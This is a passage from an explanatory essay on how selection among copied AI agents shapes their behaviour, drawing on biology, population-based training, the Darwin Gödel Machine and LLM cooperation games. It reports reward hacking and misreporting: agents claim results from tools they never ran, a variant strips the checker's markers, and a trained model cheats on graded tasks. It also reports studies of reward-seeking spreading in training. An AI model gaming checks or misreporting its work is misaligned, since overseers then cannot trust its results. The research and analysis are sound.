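If the company starts every member of a team from the same checkpoint, with the same prompt and an empty memory, there is no inherited variance within the team. Selection can then act only between teams, so the variant whose teams earn more spreads. F is 1, so the condition rF > 1 becomes r > 1, and contributing spreads exactly when it produces more than it uses up.

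The inherited variance returns as soon as members of a team differ in anything their copies inherit. This can happen when an engineer edits one agent's prompt, when agents build up separate memories, or when a new member joins from another lineage. Each of these changes lowers F.

Another robot experiment, in *Genetic Team Composition and Level of Selection in the Evolution of Cooperation* (Waibel, Keller and Floreano, 2009), compared teams of clones with teams of robots that had unrelated genomes. Selection acted on either each robot's score or the team's total. In each condition, 100 teams of ten simulated robots evolved for 300 generations, and the experiment was repeated twenty times. In the most relevant task, six small tokens earned one point each for the robot that delivered them. Four large tokens each needed at least two robots to move them and earned one point for every team member,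 including those that hadn't helped. A robot therefore gained on its teammates by delivering small tokens but not by helping with large ones.

Clone teams did equally well whether the experimenters scored robots individually or as a team, and they outperformed mixed teams in both cases. When scored individually, robots in mixed teams delivered most of the small tokens but few of the large ones. Mixed teams scored as a team went for the large tokens, but their total was no higher. A team's total is a poor guide to which members performed well, so weak robots in strong teams get copied too. For the same reason, mixed teams scored as a team did worst in a simpler task with only small tokens, where no robot needed help.

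In a further run, the experimenters changed the scoring of mixed teams after 300 generations. Until then, each large token had given five points to each of the two robots that carried it. Afterwards, it gave one point to each of the team's ten members. A large token was worth ten points to the team under both rules, but after the change robots soon turned to small tokens, and the team total had fallen significantly by generation 500. The robots still collected some large tokens, probably because their simple controllers couldn't reliably tell the two sizes apart.

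*Evolutionary robotics simulations help explain why reciprocity is rare in nature* (2016) compares robots that always worked beside a clone of themselves to robots that had random, unrelated partners. After 500 generations, helping was common in all ten runs with clones. In all ten runs with random partners, the robots helped less often than they would have by accident, which means they had evolved to avoid helping.

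### Why identical weights are not enough

Scoring the robots in a clone team separately made no difference because the rule gave each robot copies in proportion to its score. Under such a rule, ten clones' chances of being copied add up to their team's chance. Waibel and colleagues warn that this can fail to hold under other rules, so the clone teams don't show that copies of one model have nothing to compete over regardless of how the company scores them.

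Suppose clone teams X and Y have ten agents each. Every agent in X earns 12 units. In Y, one agent happens to get most of the compute and earns 20, while the other nine earn 8 each. Team X earns more in total, 120 units against 92, but a script that copied only the single best agent would choose Y's variant every week. Waibel and colleagues tried a milder rule of this kind, keeping the best 30%, and found no significant difference between individual and team scoring in any of their tasks. The risk of choosing the worse team's variant probably grows as the rule selects fewer agents.

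Agents with the same weights can also behave differently because of where they start or what they learn as they work. This affects selection if the company copies an agent's memory along with its weights. An agent that skips the shared checks because of its notes will outscore its nine teammates, and the Friday script will then copy those notes. The weights are still identical across the team, but memory is now an inherited trait that varies among its members.

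Training can produce the same result without any copying. In the pool of twenty from the previous section, an agent that skips its contribution gains less than the others lose. If further training rewards each instance only for its own earnings, it reinforces skipping, because other instances bear the loss. All twenty share the updated weights, so they all start to skip, and each ends up with less than before. The instances have a common interest only if the reward for each one includes its effect on the others.

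### Selecting hens by the cage

Animal breeders faced this problem with hens. Hens in shared cages peck and sometimes kill one another, so a hen can lay well partly by harming her cagemates. Muir (1996), in *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages*, describes a breeding programme that began with White Leghorns in 1982. The breeders caged each family of hens with the same father together, and selected or rejected the whole family. *The prospects of selection for social genetic effects to improve welfare* (2014) reports that each cage held nine birds.

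Annual mortality fell from 68% in the second generation to 8.8% in the sixth, and eggs per hen housed rose from 91 to 237. Most of the improvement in survival came by the third generation. Hens from an unselected line had a mortality of 9.1%, but they lived one to a cage, where no other hen could peck them. We therefore can't use them to judge what would have happened in crowded cages without selection.

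A better comparison is with hens from the same original stock that breeders selected individually for egg production. Muir, Bijma and Schinckel (2013), in *Multilevel Selection with Kin and Non-Kin Groups, Experimental Results with Japanese Quail*, note that these hens laid fewer eggs, pecked each other heavily and died more often. This would be expected if the best layers also tended to be the hens that bullied others most.

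The hen programme both scored groups and made each group a family, whereas the quail experiment kept the selection method the same and changed only the housing. Sixteen birds shared a cage and a feeding trough about 15 centimetres long. One line lived in family cages, where all sixteen birds had the same father, and the other in random cages, where no two did. The breeders ranked individual birds by their expected genetic contribution to weight at 43 days, and recorded a weight of zero for birds that died early. Over 17 rounds of selection, weight rose by 1.30 grams per round in the family cages and 0.13 grams in the random cages. Mortality was 6.6% in the family cages and 8.5% in the random cages.

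So housing birds by family made the response about ten times larger, but part of the increase came from the ranking method. The method takes a bird's relatives into account, so when they all live in one cage, it gives some weight to the cage's results and partly ranks groups as well as individuals.

Selection between groups can also work when groups form at random, because chance still makes them differ. The 2014 review describes experiments in which Wade selected groups of flour beetles for larger or smaller populations. Selection of randomly formed groups worked in both directions, while selection of individual beetles did not.

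### Learning agents with a shared reward

Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2018) at DeepMind applied these ideas to agents that also learn during their lifetimes. In *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior*, they trained a population of 50 agents that played in groups of five. In Cleanup, a test of free-riding, apples grew only if some agents left the orchard to clean a polluted water source, which earned them nothing. In Harvest, a test of overuse, apples grew back only where other apples were left nearby, so greedy picking ruined the orchard.

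Agents learned from their own reward, and the training procedure copied those with higher individual returns. The total score went to zero in Cleanup, and in Harvest it settled at 400, which is what five agents get by picking as fast as they can. The experimenters then gave every agent a small *reward network*, an inherited add-on that could make an agent find other agents' gains or losses rewarding. When partners were random and each network evolved according to its own agent's return, the networks didn't help in Cleanup and helped only moderately in Harvest. They mostly evolved to be selfish.

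Two changes solved both games. The first matched cooperative agents with each other, which raises assortment. Without the reward networks, matching did not help, probably because learning from their own reward kept pulling agents back to selfish play. The second gave all five players in a game the same reward network and copied that network according to the group's total return. The rest of each agent still evolved based on individual return, and partners were random. In terms of the Price equation, the reward network did not vary within a game, so selection could act on it only between groups.

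Both solutions needed information that may be hard to get. Every agent could see exactly what the others earned, and the matching relied on an accurate measure of how cooperative each agent had recently been. An agent that could fake this measure would get the best partners.

Later work has looked at what the group's score should measure. Schossau, Shirmohammadi and Hintze (2025), in *Incentivising cooperation by judging a group's performance by its weakest member*, had four agents collect food in a small grid world and let them hand food to one another. Every member of a group received the same score, which was the group's average, best or worst individual result. The experimenters evolved both clones and random groups for 50,000 generations, and ran a separate version with reinforcement learning. Scoring by the worst result produced both high performance and an even distribution of food.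 Shared scores alone had not ensured this, since a group can do well on average while one member gets very little.

Schossau and colleagues do not claim that their method is ready for real systems such as self-driving cars. Their agents, like the robots and the DeepMind agents, were small networks with no prior knowledge. These experiments are good tests of how grouping and scoring affect selection, but they are weaker evidence about language models, which begin with habits learned from human text and may cooperate or cheat before any selection.

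### One process or two descriptions?

Biologists have argued for decades over whether *group selection*, in which groups of altruists outgrow other groups, is a different process from *kin selection*, in which altruists help others who carry the same trait. Group selection lost most of its support in the 1960s, when John Maynard Smith and George C. Williams argued that selection inside groups would usually overwhelm it. David Sloan Wilson and the philosopher Elliott Sober revived it in the 1990s, treating groups as one of several levels at which selection acts. In 2010, Martin Nowak, Corina Tarnita and E. O. Wilson argued in *Nature* that Hamilton's approach explained too little and that selection between groups was needed. In a reply, 137 biologists said the three had misunderstood the theory.

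In the game with two teams, the dispute is only about wording. The condition rF > 1 and Hamilton's rule are the same inequality rearranged, and both give a margin of 0.08. Some hold that the two theories are always equivalent, provided that relatedness means statistical similarity and not just family ties.

The objections concern more complicated cases, such as when each further contribution adds less than the last. Then b and c have no fixed values, because they depend on how many others contribute. Hamilton's rule still holds if b and c are defined as averages over the current population, but these averages have to be recalculated every round, and critics reply that the rule then describes what happened without predicting anything. Matthijs van Veelen and colleagues, who argued in 2012 that the two theories are not equivalent, similarly object that people use the Price equation as a model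 when it is a mathematical identity.

Splitting selection into two levels can also mislead. If the members of two teams have no effect on one another, but one team happens to have the better programmers, that team will still leave more copies. The between-group term will then be positive even though the grouping did not change how many copies any agent left.

The choice between the two accounts depends mostly on how a company organises its copied agents' work. If teams are fixed, separating selection within teams from selection between them makes it clear which term a new copying rule would change. Hamilton's version is easier to use if agents pick partners across the whole company and teams have no clear boundaries.

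## What changes when agents are copied by score

In the two-team example, agents left copies in proportion to what they earned from a pool. Developers more often give each agent a score, such as the number of its fixes that passed the tests, and copy the highest scorers. This amounts to selective breeding. When a farmer breeds the hens that lay best, the chicks inherit their other traits too. Similarly, a score measures one thing an agent does, but its copies inherit its whole prompt, memory and weights.

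*Alignment by Socialization* (2026) points out that this kind of selection is already routine. A training loop can run many instances of a model, carry forward those whose actions earned a reward, and drop the rest. A customer gives the next job to the instance that completed the last one. Developers also build sandboxes, closed test environments where an automatic scorer checks only whether the agent completed its task. An agent that completes the task harmfully scores as well as one that does it properly.

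### Population-based training

Max Jaderberg and colleagues at DeepMind introduced population-based training in 2017. A run might train 40 neural networks side by side. Each has its own hyperparameters, which are settings such as the learning rate (how far the weights move at each update). The procedure repeats five steps:

1. Every network trains for a while with its own settings.
2. The program scores every network on a measure the developers have chosen.
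3. It overwrites each network in the bottom fifth with the weights and settings of a random network from the top fifth.
4. It changes the copied settings slightly, for instance by multiplying each one by 0.8 or 1.2.
5. All 40 networks go back to training.

The copies inherit everything the parent has learned, so they don't have to learn it again. The score used to select agents can also differ from what their training improves. In a translation experiment, the networks trained by predicting the next word, but the program selected them by how closely their translations matched human ones.

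Copying a network copies both its weights and its settings, so a mediocre learning rate can spread because it belonged to a network with good weights. The scoring also favors short-term gains. Lowering the learning rate usually brings a quick improvement but slower progress later, and networks that have just improved quickly are the ones that get copied. Valentin Dalibard and Jaderberg described this greediness in 2021 and proposed a version of the method that also takes into account how fast a network is improving.

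### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang, Shengran Hu and colleagues presented in 2025, breeds coding agents without replacing any of them. The underlying language model stays fixed, and each agent rewrites its own code to produce a child. Every child that can still edit code joins an archive, and any agent in the archive that hasn't yet reached a perfect score may become a parent. If an agent solves a share α of the test problems and already has n working children, its chance of selection is proportional to

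1 / (1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + n).

The first factor favours high scorers. An agent that solves 50% of the problems gets a value of 0.5, and one that solves 20% gets about 0.047, so the better agent is roughly ten times as likely to be chosen. The second factor lowers an agent's chance of being chosen with each child it has. Once the better agent has ten children, it is about as likely to be chosen as a childless agent that solves 20%. This slows a takeover by a single agent, but not necessarily by its descendants, because each child enters the archive with no children of its own.

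In 80 rounds, the best agent's score on SWE-bench, a collection of real bugs from open-source projects, rose from 20% to 50%. The researchers had also noticed agents reporting results from tools they had never run, so in a smaller experiment they scored agents on how rarely this happened. One variant got a perfect score by removing the markers that the checking code looked for. Copying agents by that score would favor this variant, although it hadn't solved the problem.

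### How much of a high score copies inherit

Breeders predict the result of one round of selection with the *breeder's equation*:

Δz̄ = h²S.

S is the selection differential, the amount by which the chosen parents' average exceeds the population's average, counting each parent once per copy. The heritability, h², is the fraction of that difference that appears in the offspring.

Suppose the company's twenty agents average 50 fixes a week. The top five average 62, the middle ten 50 and the bottom five 38. Counting the top five twice and dropping the bottom five gives a parents' average of 56, so S is 6. If the scores involved no luck, next week's average would be 56. But if luck with easy bugs accounts for 70% of the variance in the scores, h² is 0.3 and the average rises by only 1.8, to 51.8.

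In the Price equation, S is the covariance term, +6. The transmission term is −4.2, because the scores of lucky agents' copies fall back towards the average. Software copies are exact, so low heritability comes mainly from noisy scoring. The company could average each agent's score over four weeks, which would raise h² from 0.3 to 0.63 if luck is independent from week to week. Each round of selection would then produce about 45% more improvement. But each round would take four times as long, so the company would improve its agents faster by selecting on noisy scores every week.

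### Correlated traits

The breeder's equation follows one trait, but selecting for one trait usually changes others. Dmitry Belyaev, a Soviet geneticist, began breeding silver foxes for tameness in 1959. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, recall that within a few generations the foxes also had spotted coats, floppy ears and curled tails. (Some of these traits may be older, since Belyaev's foxes came from fur-farm stock that people had bred for decades.)

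In 1983 the biologists Russell Lande and Stevan Arnold showed how to separate selection on a trait from selection on the traits tied to it. They regressed relative fitness on all the measured traits at once. The slope for each trait, β, is the change in fitness that goes with one more unit of that trait while the others stay the same. For two traits, the response to selection is then

change in trait 1 = V₁β₁ + Cβ₂

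change in trait 2 = Cβ₁ + V₂β₂,

where V₁ and V₂ are the inherited variances of the traits and C is their inherited covariance. Even if trait 2 has no effect on fitness at all, so that β₂ is zero, it still changes by Cβ₁.

At the company, agents that fix more bugs may also run more tests. If each additional fix goes with three more hours of computing, the 1.8 fixes gained in the example bring 5.4 more hours of computing per agent, even though the script didn't use computing time to choose which agents to copy. If the company responds by copying the agents that use the least computing time, β₁ becomes zero and β₂ lowers computing time, so the number of fixes also falls.

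### What a price on tokens did to accuracy

Pilgrim and colleagues built this situation into the two simulated markets from the opening section. One market fined agents 500 units for a wrong answer, and the other charged them 1 unit per token. A language model multiplies long numbers much more accurately when it writes out the steps, so accuracy and token use were linked from the start.

The market that charged for tokens paid 100 units for any answer, right or wrong. Over 25 rounds accuracy there fell from 37% to 10%. The averages over ten runs of each condition were:

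| | Fines for wrong answers | Charges for tokens | No selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, first and last round | 37% → 94% | 37% → 10% | 38% → 67% |
| Tokens per answer | 312 → 443 | 309 → 160 | 310 → 383 |
| Tokens per correct answer | 843 → 471 | 835 → 1,600 | 816 → 572 |
| Agents replaced per round | 0.74 | 1.99 | 2 |
| Founding lineages left out of 20 | 5.1 | 1.3 | 6.7 |
| Share of the largest lineage | 47% | 93% | 32% |

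The third row is the average number of tokens divided by the average accuracy. The market that charged for tokens used almost twice as many per correct answer as the other market. The evolved prompts show why. In the last rounds, agents in the market that charged for tokens had instructions such as "You are a silent calculator" and "no reasoning, no steps shown, no explanation", while prompts in the other market asked for step-by-step work and double-checking.

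If the population's product is correct answers, the terse prompts are self-serving variants by the definition used here. They left more copies, while the twenty agents' combined output fell from about seven correct answers a round to two. The agents never knew the payment rule, so they were not scheming, and someone checking one of them for bad intentions would have found only an instruction to be brief.

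Accuracy drifted upwards to 67% in the control without selection, so the rewording can't explain the fall to 10% with selection. The gap between the two in the last round was far too large to be due to chance. Pilgrim and colleagues attribute three of the four changes in the two markets to selection. The exception is the rise in token use in the market where wrong answers cost money, because the final 443 tokens were not clearly different from the control's 383.

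The market with fines replaced only about 18 agents per run but lost about 15 of its 20 founding lineages, while the control replaced about 50 and lost 13. The market removed agents with weak prompts, whereas many of the agents removed in the control came from lineages that had other members left. The market that charged for tokens was harsher. Agents there broke even at 100 tokens but still averaged 160 after 25 rounds, so the typical agent was still heading for bankruptcy and selection did not ease. In the market with fines, agents broke even at 80% accuracy, and the population had passed that level by the end.

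Accuracy and token use correlated at 0.82 across all 1,751 agents. The correlation was nearly as strong in the control as in the markets, so the link comes from the model rather than selection. That makes the outcome predictable in this case. Pilgrim and colleagues chose a link researchers already knew about, and they expect that some others will be harder to foresee.

The experiment used one model, one kind of task and settings tuned in a pilot. The agents never traded or communicated, and no market priced both token use and accuracy, but the published numbers allow a rough estimate of how such a market would work. The agents that evolved under fines used 283 more tokens per answer than the terse ones but were right 84 percentage points more often. If agents were charged one unit per token and fined for wrong answers, the accurate ones would come out ahead as long as the fine was above about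 337 units. With the actual fine of 500 they would win, at least against these opponents. The collapse therefore depends on a buyer who checks the bill but seldom checks the answers, which is common where checking is expensive.

### Faithful copies and fast copies

Breeding by score can also damage the copying process. Hintze tested this with populations of his self-replicating language models. He chose a poor copier as the ancestor, one that copied its genome exactly only 5.5% of the time.

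Each generation had 100 models, and each model had a budget of 40 trillion arithmetic operations. Its own training used part of this budget, and each offspring used another trillion operations. Training the ancestor took 15.6 trillion, which left enough for 24 offspring. The experiment drew the next generation's 100 models at random from all the offspring. It used no score, so a model's success depended on how many offspring it could produce within its budget and how many of those could reproduce.

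After 16 generations, exact copies had risen from 5.5% to 92% of a model's offspring. The population almost died out in generations 1 to 3, when only 7 to 12 of the 100 models could reproduce. Two mutations, one that widened the network and one that made it learn faster, then spread to every surviving model. The wider network took more training, so the first model with it could produce only 21 offspring, while the ancestor had 24. But 12 of the 21 were exact copies, compared with 2 of the ancestor's 24.

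In an earlier experiment, Hintze selected parents by speed alone, with an agent's chance of being drawn inversely proportional to how long it trained. In generation 17, a mutant whose settings had been destroyed barely trained, so it was drawn as a parent 99 times out of 100. Its offspring couldn't reproduce, and the population died out in generation 18.

The broken mutant was the most successful parent of its generation by the measure the procedure used, but none of its offspring produced offspring. This was a single run with very small models, and a company with backups could start again.

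Hintze also tested what happens to inherited material that is not selected for. Populations were too expensive to run for hundreds of generations, so he followed single lineages, keeping only the best child at each step. One genome carried a short story by Ambrose Bierce in comments that the program never used. Over 300 steps, the story lost its title and parts of words, and shrank from 2,141 bytes to 1,282. Another lineage began with 100 facts that its model could answer questions about. After 300 steps, 26 of the lines containing them had changed, and the model answered 84 questions correctly.

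A third lineage was scored only on a task in which a simulated agent had to catch small falling blocks and avoid large ones. It went from random performance to a perfect score in 107 steps. A mutation at step 2 often doubled the resources needed to make a copy, and it persisted because resource use wasn't part of the score.

Chance has more influence in a lineage of one than in a population of 100, so these rates don't carry over. Some of the change may also have been selection rather than drift, since a shorter story made copies cheaper and that lineage was selected partly on cost. The company's prompts could still drift in the same way. For example, each prompt might contain a rule against touching other agents' files that no test checks. If a model rewords the winning prompts every Friday, the rule can disappear from one lineage after another even if no agent benefits from losing it.

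### Selection inside one model

*Reinforcement learning* is training that makes rewarded behaviour more likely. In GRPO, a common version for language models, the model writes several answers to a question and a program scores each one. The training then adjusts the model's weights so that answers with above-average scores become more probable and the rest less probable. The possible answers can be treated as a population in which each answer's share is its probability, although nobody copies a model. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) notes that several standard learning rules approach the replicator equation as each update becomes very small.

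Soubki and colleagues write the change in any trait of the answers in the form of the Price equation:

ΔT = Cov(ω, s) + E(ω Δs).

Here s measures how strongly an answer shows the trait, and T is the average of s. The weight ω replaces relative fitness and is an answer's probability after an update divided by its probability before. If the trait can be read from the text, the last term is zero, because a flattering answer, for example, is equally flattering whichever version of the model wrote it. A trait can then rise without being part of the reward if it is more common in answers that become more likely. Soubki and colleagues call this trait hitchhiking.

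The test of the equation used a small model that answered four-option multiple-choice arithmetic questions. Each question came with a hint presented as coming from another person, and the reward depended only on whether the answer was correct. When the training hints were right at least half the time, the model ended up following almost every wrong hint in a separate test. When they were right 10% or 25% of the time, the hints had almost no effect by the end. The equation's estimate of the total change was within 0.033 of the measured change, on a scale where 1 means the hints fully controlled the answers.

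The equation is true by definition, so the close match shows only that samples of a model's answers are enough to follow such changes. Following hints was not really a bystander trait, because the training rewarded it as a useful shortcut. The hints were right half the time, and a model that simply repeated them scored twice as well as one that guessed.

A simulation in the same paper is a cleaner example. It gave each possible answer a quality that affected its reward and a trait that didn't, and varied the correlation between them. The trait rose when the correlation was positive and fell when it was negative. Soubki and colleagues also tracked 15 internal features of a larger model during training on word problems. Features that correlated with high reward at the start generally became more active, but they levelled off within three to five updates while the model's accuracy kept improving.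 The initial correlation predicted the direction of change fairly well but predicted its size poorly.

### Why reward-seeking might spread

AI safety researchers are especially concerned about *reward-seeking*, in which a model habitually reasons about how to get a high reward and acts accordingly. Reward-seeking need not arise, because a model could learn what earns reward in each training environment without representing the idea of reward. Similarly, the agents in the arithmetic market became brief without knowing that tokens cost money.

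*Physics of RL*, a post from March 2026, gives a toy model of when reward-seeking would spread. It divides a model's attempts at a task into those that involve reward-seeking and those that don't. If the reward-seeking attempts earn more on average, their share grows, much as a fitter variant's share does under the replicator equation. Each kind of attempt also gets better with practice. Reward-seeking can therefore win by starting with an advantage or improving faster, but it can lose if the ordinary approach becomes good enough before reward-seeking has spread.

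The number of training environments matters because learning carries over between them. Suppose an update that reinforces reward-seeking in one environment has 50% of its effect in every other environment, while an update that reinforces a trick specific to one environment has only 5% of its effect elsewhere. With one environment, both are reinforced at the same rate, but with twenty, reward-seeking gets 1 + 19 × 0.5 = 10.5 times as much reinforcement as it would with one, and the local trick gets 1.95 times as much. In the post's simulations, reward-seeking could start out rarer and still take over if there were enough environments, provided it gave an advantage on average and carried over at least as well as the local skills.

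Some of these assumptions are unrealistic, according to the post. For example, in the toy model, getting better at a task in the ordinary way doesn't improve reward-seeking attempts at it. A commenter noted that arithmetic also carries over between environments. The argument therefore supports the spread of many kinds of general skill, and reward-seeking is only one candidate. Another commenter wanted the model to include a penalty for learning, which could favour one general strategy over many local ones, or count against reward-seeking if it needs the local skills anyway.

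*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., Apollo Research, 2026) introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common, and tests it on several models and training set-ups. The framework predicts that, with the same amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, including reward-seeking. It provides a firmer basis than the toy model for investigating why a trait became more common in a given run, but measuring a pressure towards reward-seeking in one run does not establish how strong that pressure is in others.

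Once a trait has spread, it may affect behaviour broadly or only in certain situations. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* contrasts two experiments. In 2025, Owain Evans and colleagues trained a model to write insecure code, and it began to give harmful advice on unrelated subjects. In August 2026, Richard Qi and colleagues at Anthropic trained a version of Claude on the most flawed environments they could find. It learned to cheat on graded tasks but behaved no worse than the normal model elsewhere, for instance when a user asked for help with a terrorist plot. It did misbehave in such cases when the researchers told it that it would be graded and made a grader visible. The cheating was therefore tied to signs of grading rather than to harmful behaviour in general, which nobody could have determined from the reward.

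### Where the comparison with a population fails

When the company copies one agent, the other nineteen stay the same. Reinforcement learning updates one set of weights, so making one answer more likely also changes the probability of many others. An answer can spread because it resembles a rewarded one, even if it received no reward itself. The Price equation still holds, because ω records whatever change took place, but ω then no longer measures how well the answer performed.

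Frank shows that selection and ordinary training are still mathematically close. As the members of a population become more alike, the regression slopes that describe selection turn into the gradients that ordinary training follows. But selection needs a population with different variants to reveal which direction is better, while gradient descent can calculate the direction from a single set of weights.

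Reinforcement learning still needs variety in the answers. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) studies models that can open something with a key, which usually works, or switch to a hammer when that earns a higher reward. If the switch was common enough in the models' initial training data, reinforcement learning taught most of them to use it at the right time. If it was very rare, they hardly ever tried it, so reinforcement learning kept rewarding the key and reduced the hammer's small initial probability by between a quarter and a half. At the company, an engineer could write the missing behaviour into one agent's prompt and let selection spread it.

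A population also leaves better evidence of what went wrong. After a bad month, the company can run the old and new variants side by side and trace where each edit came from. No later versions are copied from an answer, and a model in training has no other versions to compare it with unless someone saves checkpoints.

The largest difference is that copied agents draw on a shared pool of resources. In reinforcement learning, separate attempts at an arithmetic problem compete for probability, but one attempt doesn't use up another's compute or benefit from its work. A bad trait spreads among them because the reward is wrong or the trait is tied to something that earns reward. Free-riding requires agents whose actions affect one another's results, and it arises there only when several agents train together and each is rewarded for its own results.

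## What evolves when agents deal with one another

In the arithmetic markets that Pilgrim and colleagues simulated, an agent's earnings depended only on its own answers. When agents trade, bid against each other or draw on a shared resource, their earnings also depend on which other agents are present. A bidder that exaggerates its abilities may do well among honest rivals but gain nothing among other exaggerators. Selection can therefore favor different behaviors depending on the mix of agents at the start.

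In experiments with language-model agents, some populations became more generous over the generations, and others ruined the resource they depended on. Researchers tend to call any change in agents' behaviour evolution, even when no agents were copied. So to interpret each result, readers need to know whether any agents were copied, what the copies inherited, and what determined which agents were copied.

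### Giving to strangers

*Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) used the *donor game*, a standard test of cooperation. Twelve agents start with 10 units each. In every round the program pairs them and makes one of each pair the donor, who may give away any part of its holdings. The recipient gets twice what the donor gives. Everyone gains if everyone gives, but each gift leaves the donor with less. No two agents meet twice, so a recipient can't repay a donor directly. A donor sees only what its partner gave the last time that partner was a donor, what the recipient of that gift had given before, and so on for at most three steps.

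Each agent writes itself a one-sentence strategy and follows it for twelve rounds. The six agents with the highest final holdings survive, and the experimenters replace the other six with new agents. The new agents inherit strategies through their prompt, which contains the survivors' strategies and scores and an instruction to modify this advice. Each run lasts ten generations, and all agents in a run use the same model.

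Cooperation rose most consistently with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of three models tested. Average holdings grew in three of its five runs. With GPT-4o they fell slightly in all five, and with Gemini 1.5 Flash several runs improved and then crashed. In the three successful Claude runs, first-generation agents gave away an average of 50% to 54% of their holdings, compared with 44% and 47% in the other two. Vallinder and Hughes suspect that cooperation grows only when initial generosity passes a threshold, but five runs are too few to establish this.

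The written strategies changed as well. One Claude agent in the first generation opened with a gift of 40%, and one in the tenth opened with 62% and cut its gifts to partners that had given less than 24%. The corresponding GPT-4o agents opened with 20% in the first generation and 6% in the tenth. When the experimenters let donors spend resources to destroy a partner's holdings, Claude agents did so in 0.06% of encounters and ended up richer, while Gemini agents did so in 14% and ended up much poorer.

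Selection may not have caused the rise in cooperation. An agent's survival depended on its rank among twelve, so giving hurt its chances unless other agents rewarded it. Selection favoured the more generous agents in six of ten generations in the best Claude run, compared with two in the best GPT-4o run. Vallinder and Hughes call this effect quite weak, and six is close to the five expected by chance.

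They also suggest that the rewriting may have been biased. Every new agent modifies the advice it receives, and Claude may tend to make the advice more generous while GPT-4o makes it less so. This bias would appear in the transmission term of the Price equation, and it could increase cooperation without selection. The donations are consistent with this explanation. New Claude agents often gave more than the survivors whose advice they had read, and new GPT-4o agents often gave less.

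But donations can't settle the question, because most of these strategies are conditional, and an agent using the same strategy gives more when its partners are generous. Vallinder and Hughes say that a rigorous test would compare the new agents' strategies by pairing them with a fixed set of partners. Another useful test would be to choose the survivors at random, as Pilgrim and colleagues did in a control. Without such a control, the donor game shows that populations of different models end up donating different amounts under the same rules, but not how much of the difference selection produced.

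### Strategies written as programs

*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* has models write their strategies as computer programs. In the February 2026 version, six models each wrote 512 strategies when told to be "collective" and 512 when told to be "exploitative". They then turned each strategy into code that decides whether to cooperate based on the history of the game. People can inspect the code before it runs, and it needs no further calls to the model, so hundreds of agents can play at once.

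The programs played three games of 20 rounds each:

- The *public goods game* works as in the company's pool, except that contributions double instead of tripling. A player that contributes 1 unit gets 0.5 of it back in a group of four and 0.03 in a group of 64.
- In the *collective risk dilemma*, every player receives 2 units if at least half the group contributes, and nothing if fewer do. Those who don't contribute keep an extra unit, so the group does best when exactly half contribute.
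- In the *common pool resource* game, players harvest a stock that grows back, and an exploiter takes twice as much as a player that holds back. If everyone holds back, each gets 2 units a round, or 40 in total. If everyone takes double, the stock is gone after one round and each ends with 4.

To add selection, the researchers spread 512 simulated users evenly over the twelve combinations of model and instruction. In each generation, every user's agent plays four games in random groups of 4 or 64. The 64 most successful users keep their model, instruction and program. Each of the others copies the model and instruction of a user chosen with probability proportional to payoff, and 10% of these copies mutate. The copier then draws a new program from the set for that combination, so most users inherit a model and an instruction but not a particular program. A run ends when one combination has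 75% of the users, or after 200 generations.

The table gives the results of 100 runs for each game and group size. Welfare is 0% when the group does as badly as the game allows and 100% when it does as well as possible.

| Game | Group size | Most common type at the end (number of runs) | Runs that reached 75% | Average generations | Final welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 4 | Exploitative Claude (100) | 0 | 200 | 20% |
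| Public goods | 64 | Exploitative Claude (100) | 100 | 14 | 12% |
| Collective risk | 4 | Exploitative Claude (50), exploitative GPT (50) | 0 | 200 | 52% |
| Collective risk | 64 | Exploitative Claude (100) | 20 | 185 | 20% |
| Common pool | 4 | Collective Gemini (91), GPT (8) and DeepSeek (1) | 0 | 200 | 73% |
| Common pool | 64 | Exploitative Claude (98), exploitative Gemini (2) | 4 | 198 | 5% |

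Exploitative agents came out ahead in five of the six settings. Claude Haiku 4.5's exploitative programs were nearly all alike and defected consistently, so they gained from any agent that cooperated. In the public goods game with groups of 64, they reached 75% of the population in an average of 14 generations.

The common pool is the exception, and only in groups of four. The game's arithmetic explains much of this. If a share h of the players holds back each round, h/2 of the stock remains after the harvest, and this can at most triple before the next round. The stock therefore shrinks every round unless 3h/2 is greater than 1, so more than two thirds of the players must hold back to sustain it.

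Suppose half the users have agents that always hold back and the other half have agents that never do. Chance then puts three or more restrained agents in 31% of the groups of four, and those groups keep their stock. In fewer than 1% of groups of 64 are at least two-thirds of the agents restrained, so almost every group collapses, and the exploiters in each get the larger share of the stock. The researchers attribute the result in small groups to group selection. This is the same effect as in the two-team example, but here random grouping alone produces it.

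### A different winner in the revised version

The researchers published a revised version in May 2026 with three models, only one of which, Claude Haiku 4.5, was in the first version. They replaced the word "exploitative" with four milder ones, such as "selfish" and "opportunistic". They also changed the copying rule so that a user compares its payoff with another user's and is more likely to switch the further behind it is. Runs last 2,000 generations, and the population settles into a fluctuating mixture.

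Group size mattered as much as before. When each agent played 16 games per generation, which changed little compared with the main results for four games, the final populations looked like this:

| | Public goods | Collective risk | Common pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collective agents, groups of 4 | 40% | 19% | 54% |
| Collective agents, groups of 64 | 10% | 9% | 20% |
| Welfare, groups of 4 | 63% | 57% | 90% |
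| Welfare, groups of 64 | 4% | 23% | 14% |

The winning model changed, however. In groups of 64, selfish GPT-5.4 Mini agents made up 66% of the population in the public goods game and 79% in the collective risk dilemma. Selfish agents from the Claude model that had dominated the first version made up 6% in each. The opponents, the wording and the copying rule had all changed, so these experiments can't show which change caused Claude's decline. But they show that a model's success in one such population is weak evidence that it will succeed in another.

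The revised version also varies how strongly users respond to differences in payoff. In the public goods game with groups of four, using the same models and mutations, collective agents made up 53% of the population under weak selection and 18% under strong selection, and welfare fell from 71% to 49%. This is better evidence that selection works against cooperation than a single run that ends badly, because the outcome got worse as selection got stronger.

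In the common pool with groups of four, welfare was still 94% even though strong selection left only 12% collective agents. Selfish Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite agents had taken 87% of the places, and they sustain the shared stock when they play among themselves. Gemini's selfish programs cooperate in the first round far more often than those of the other models. An agent with a selfish instruction is therefore not always a self-serving variant, and whether it lowers the group's total depends on how the model interprets the instruction.

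### Whether newer models do worse for the group

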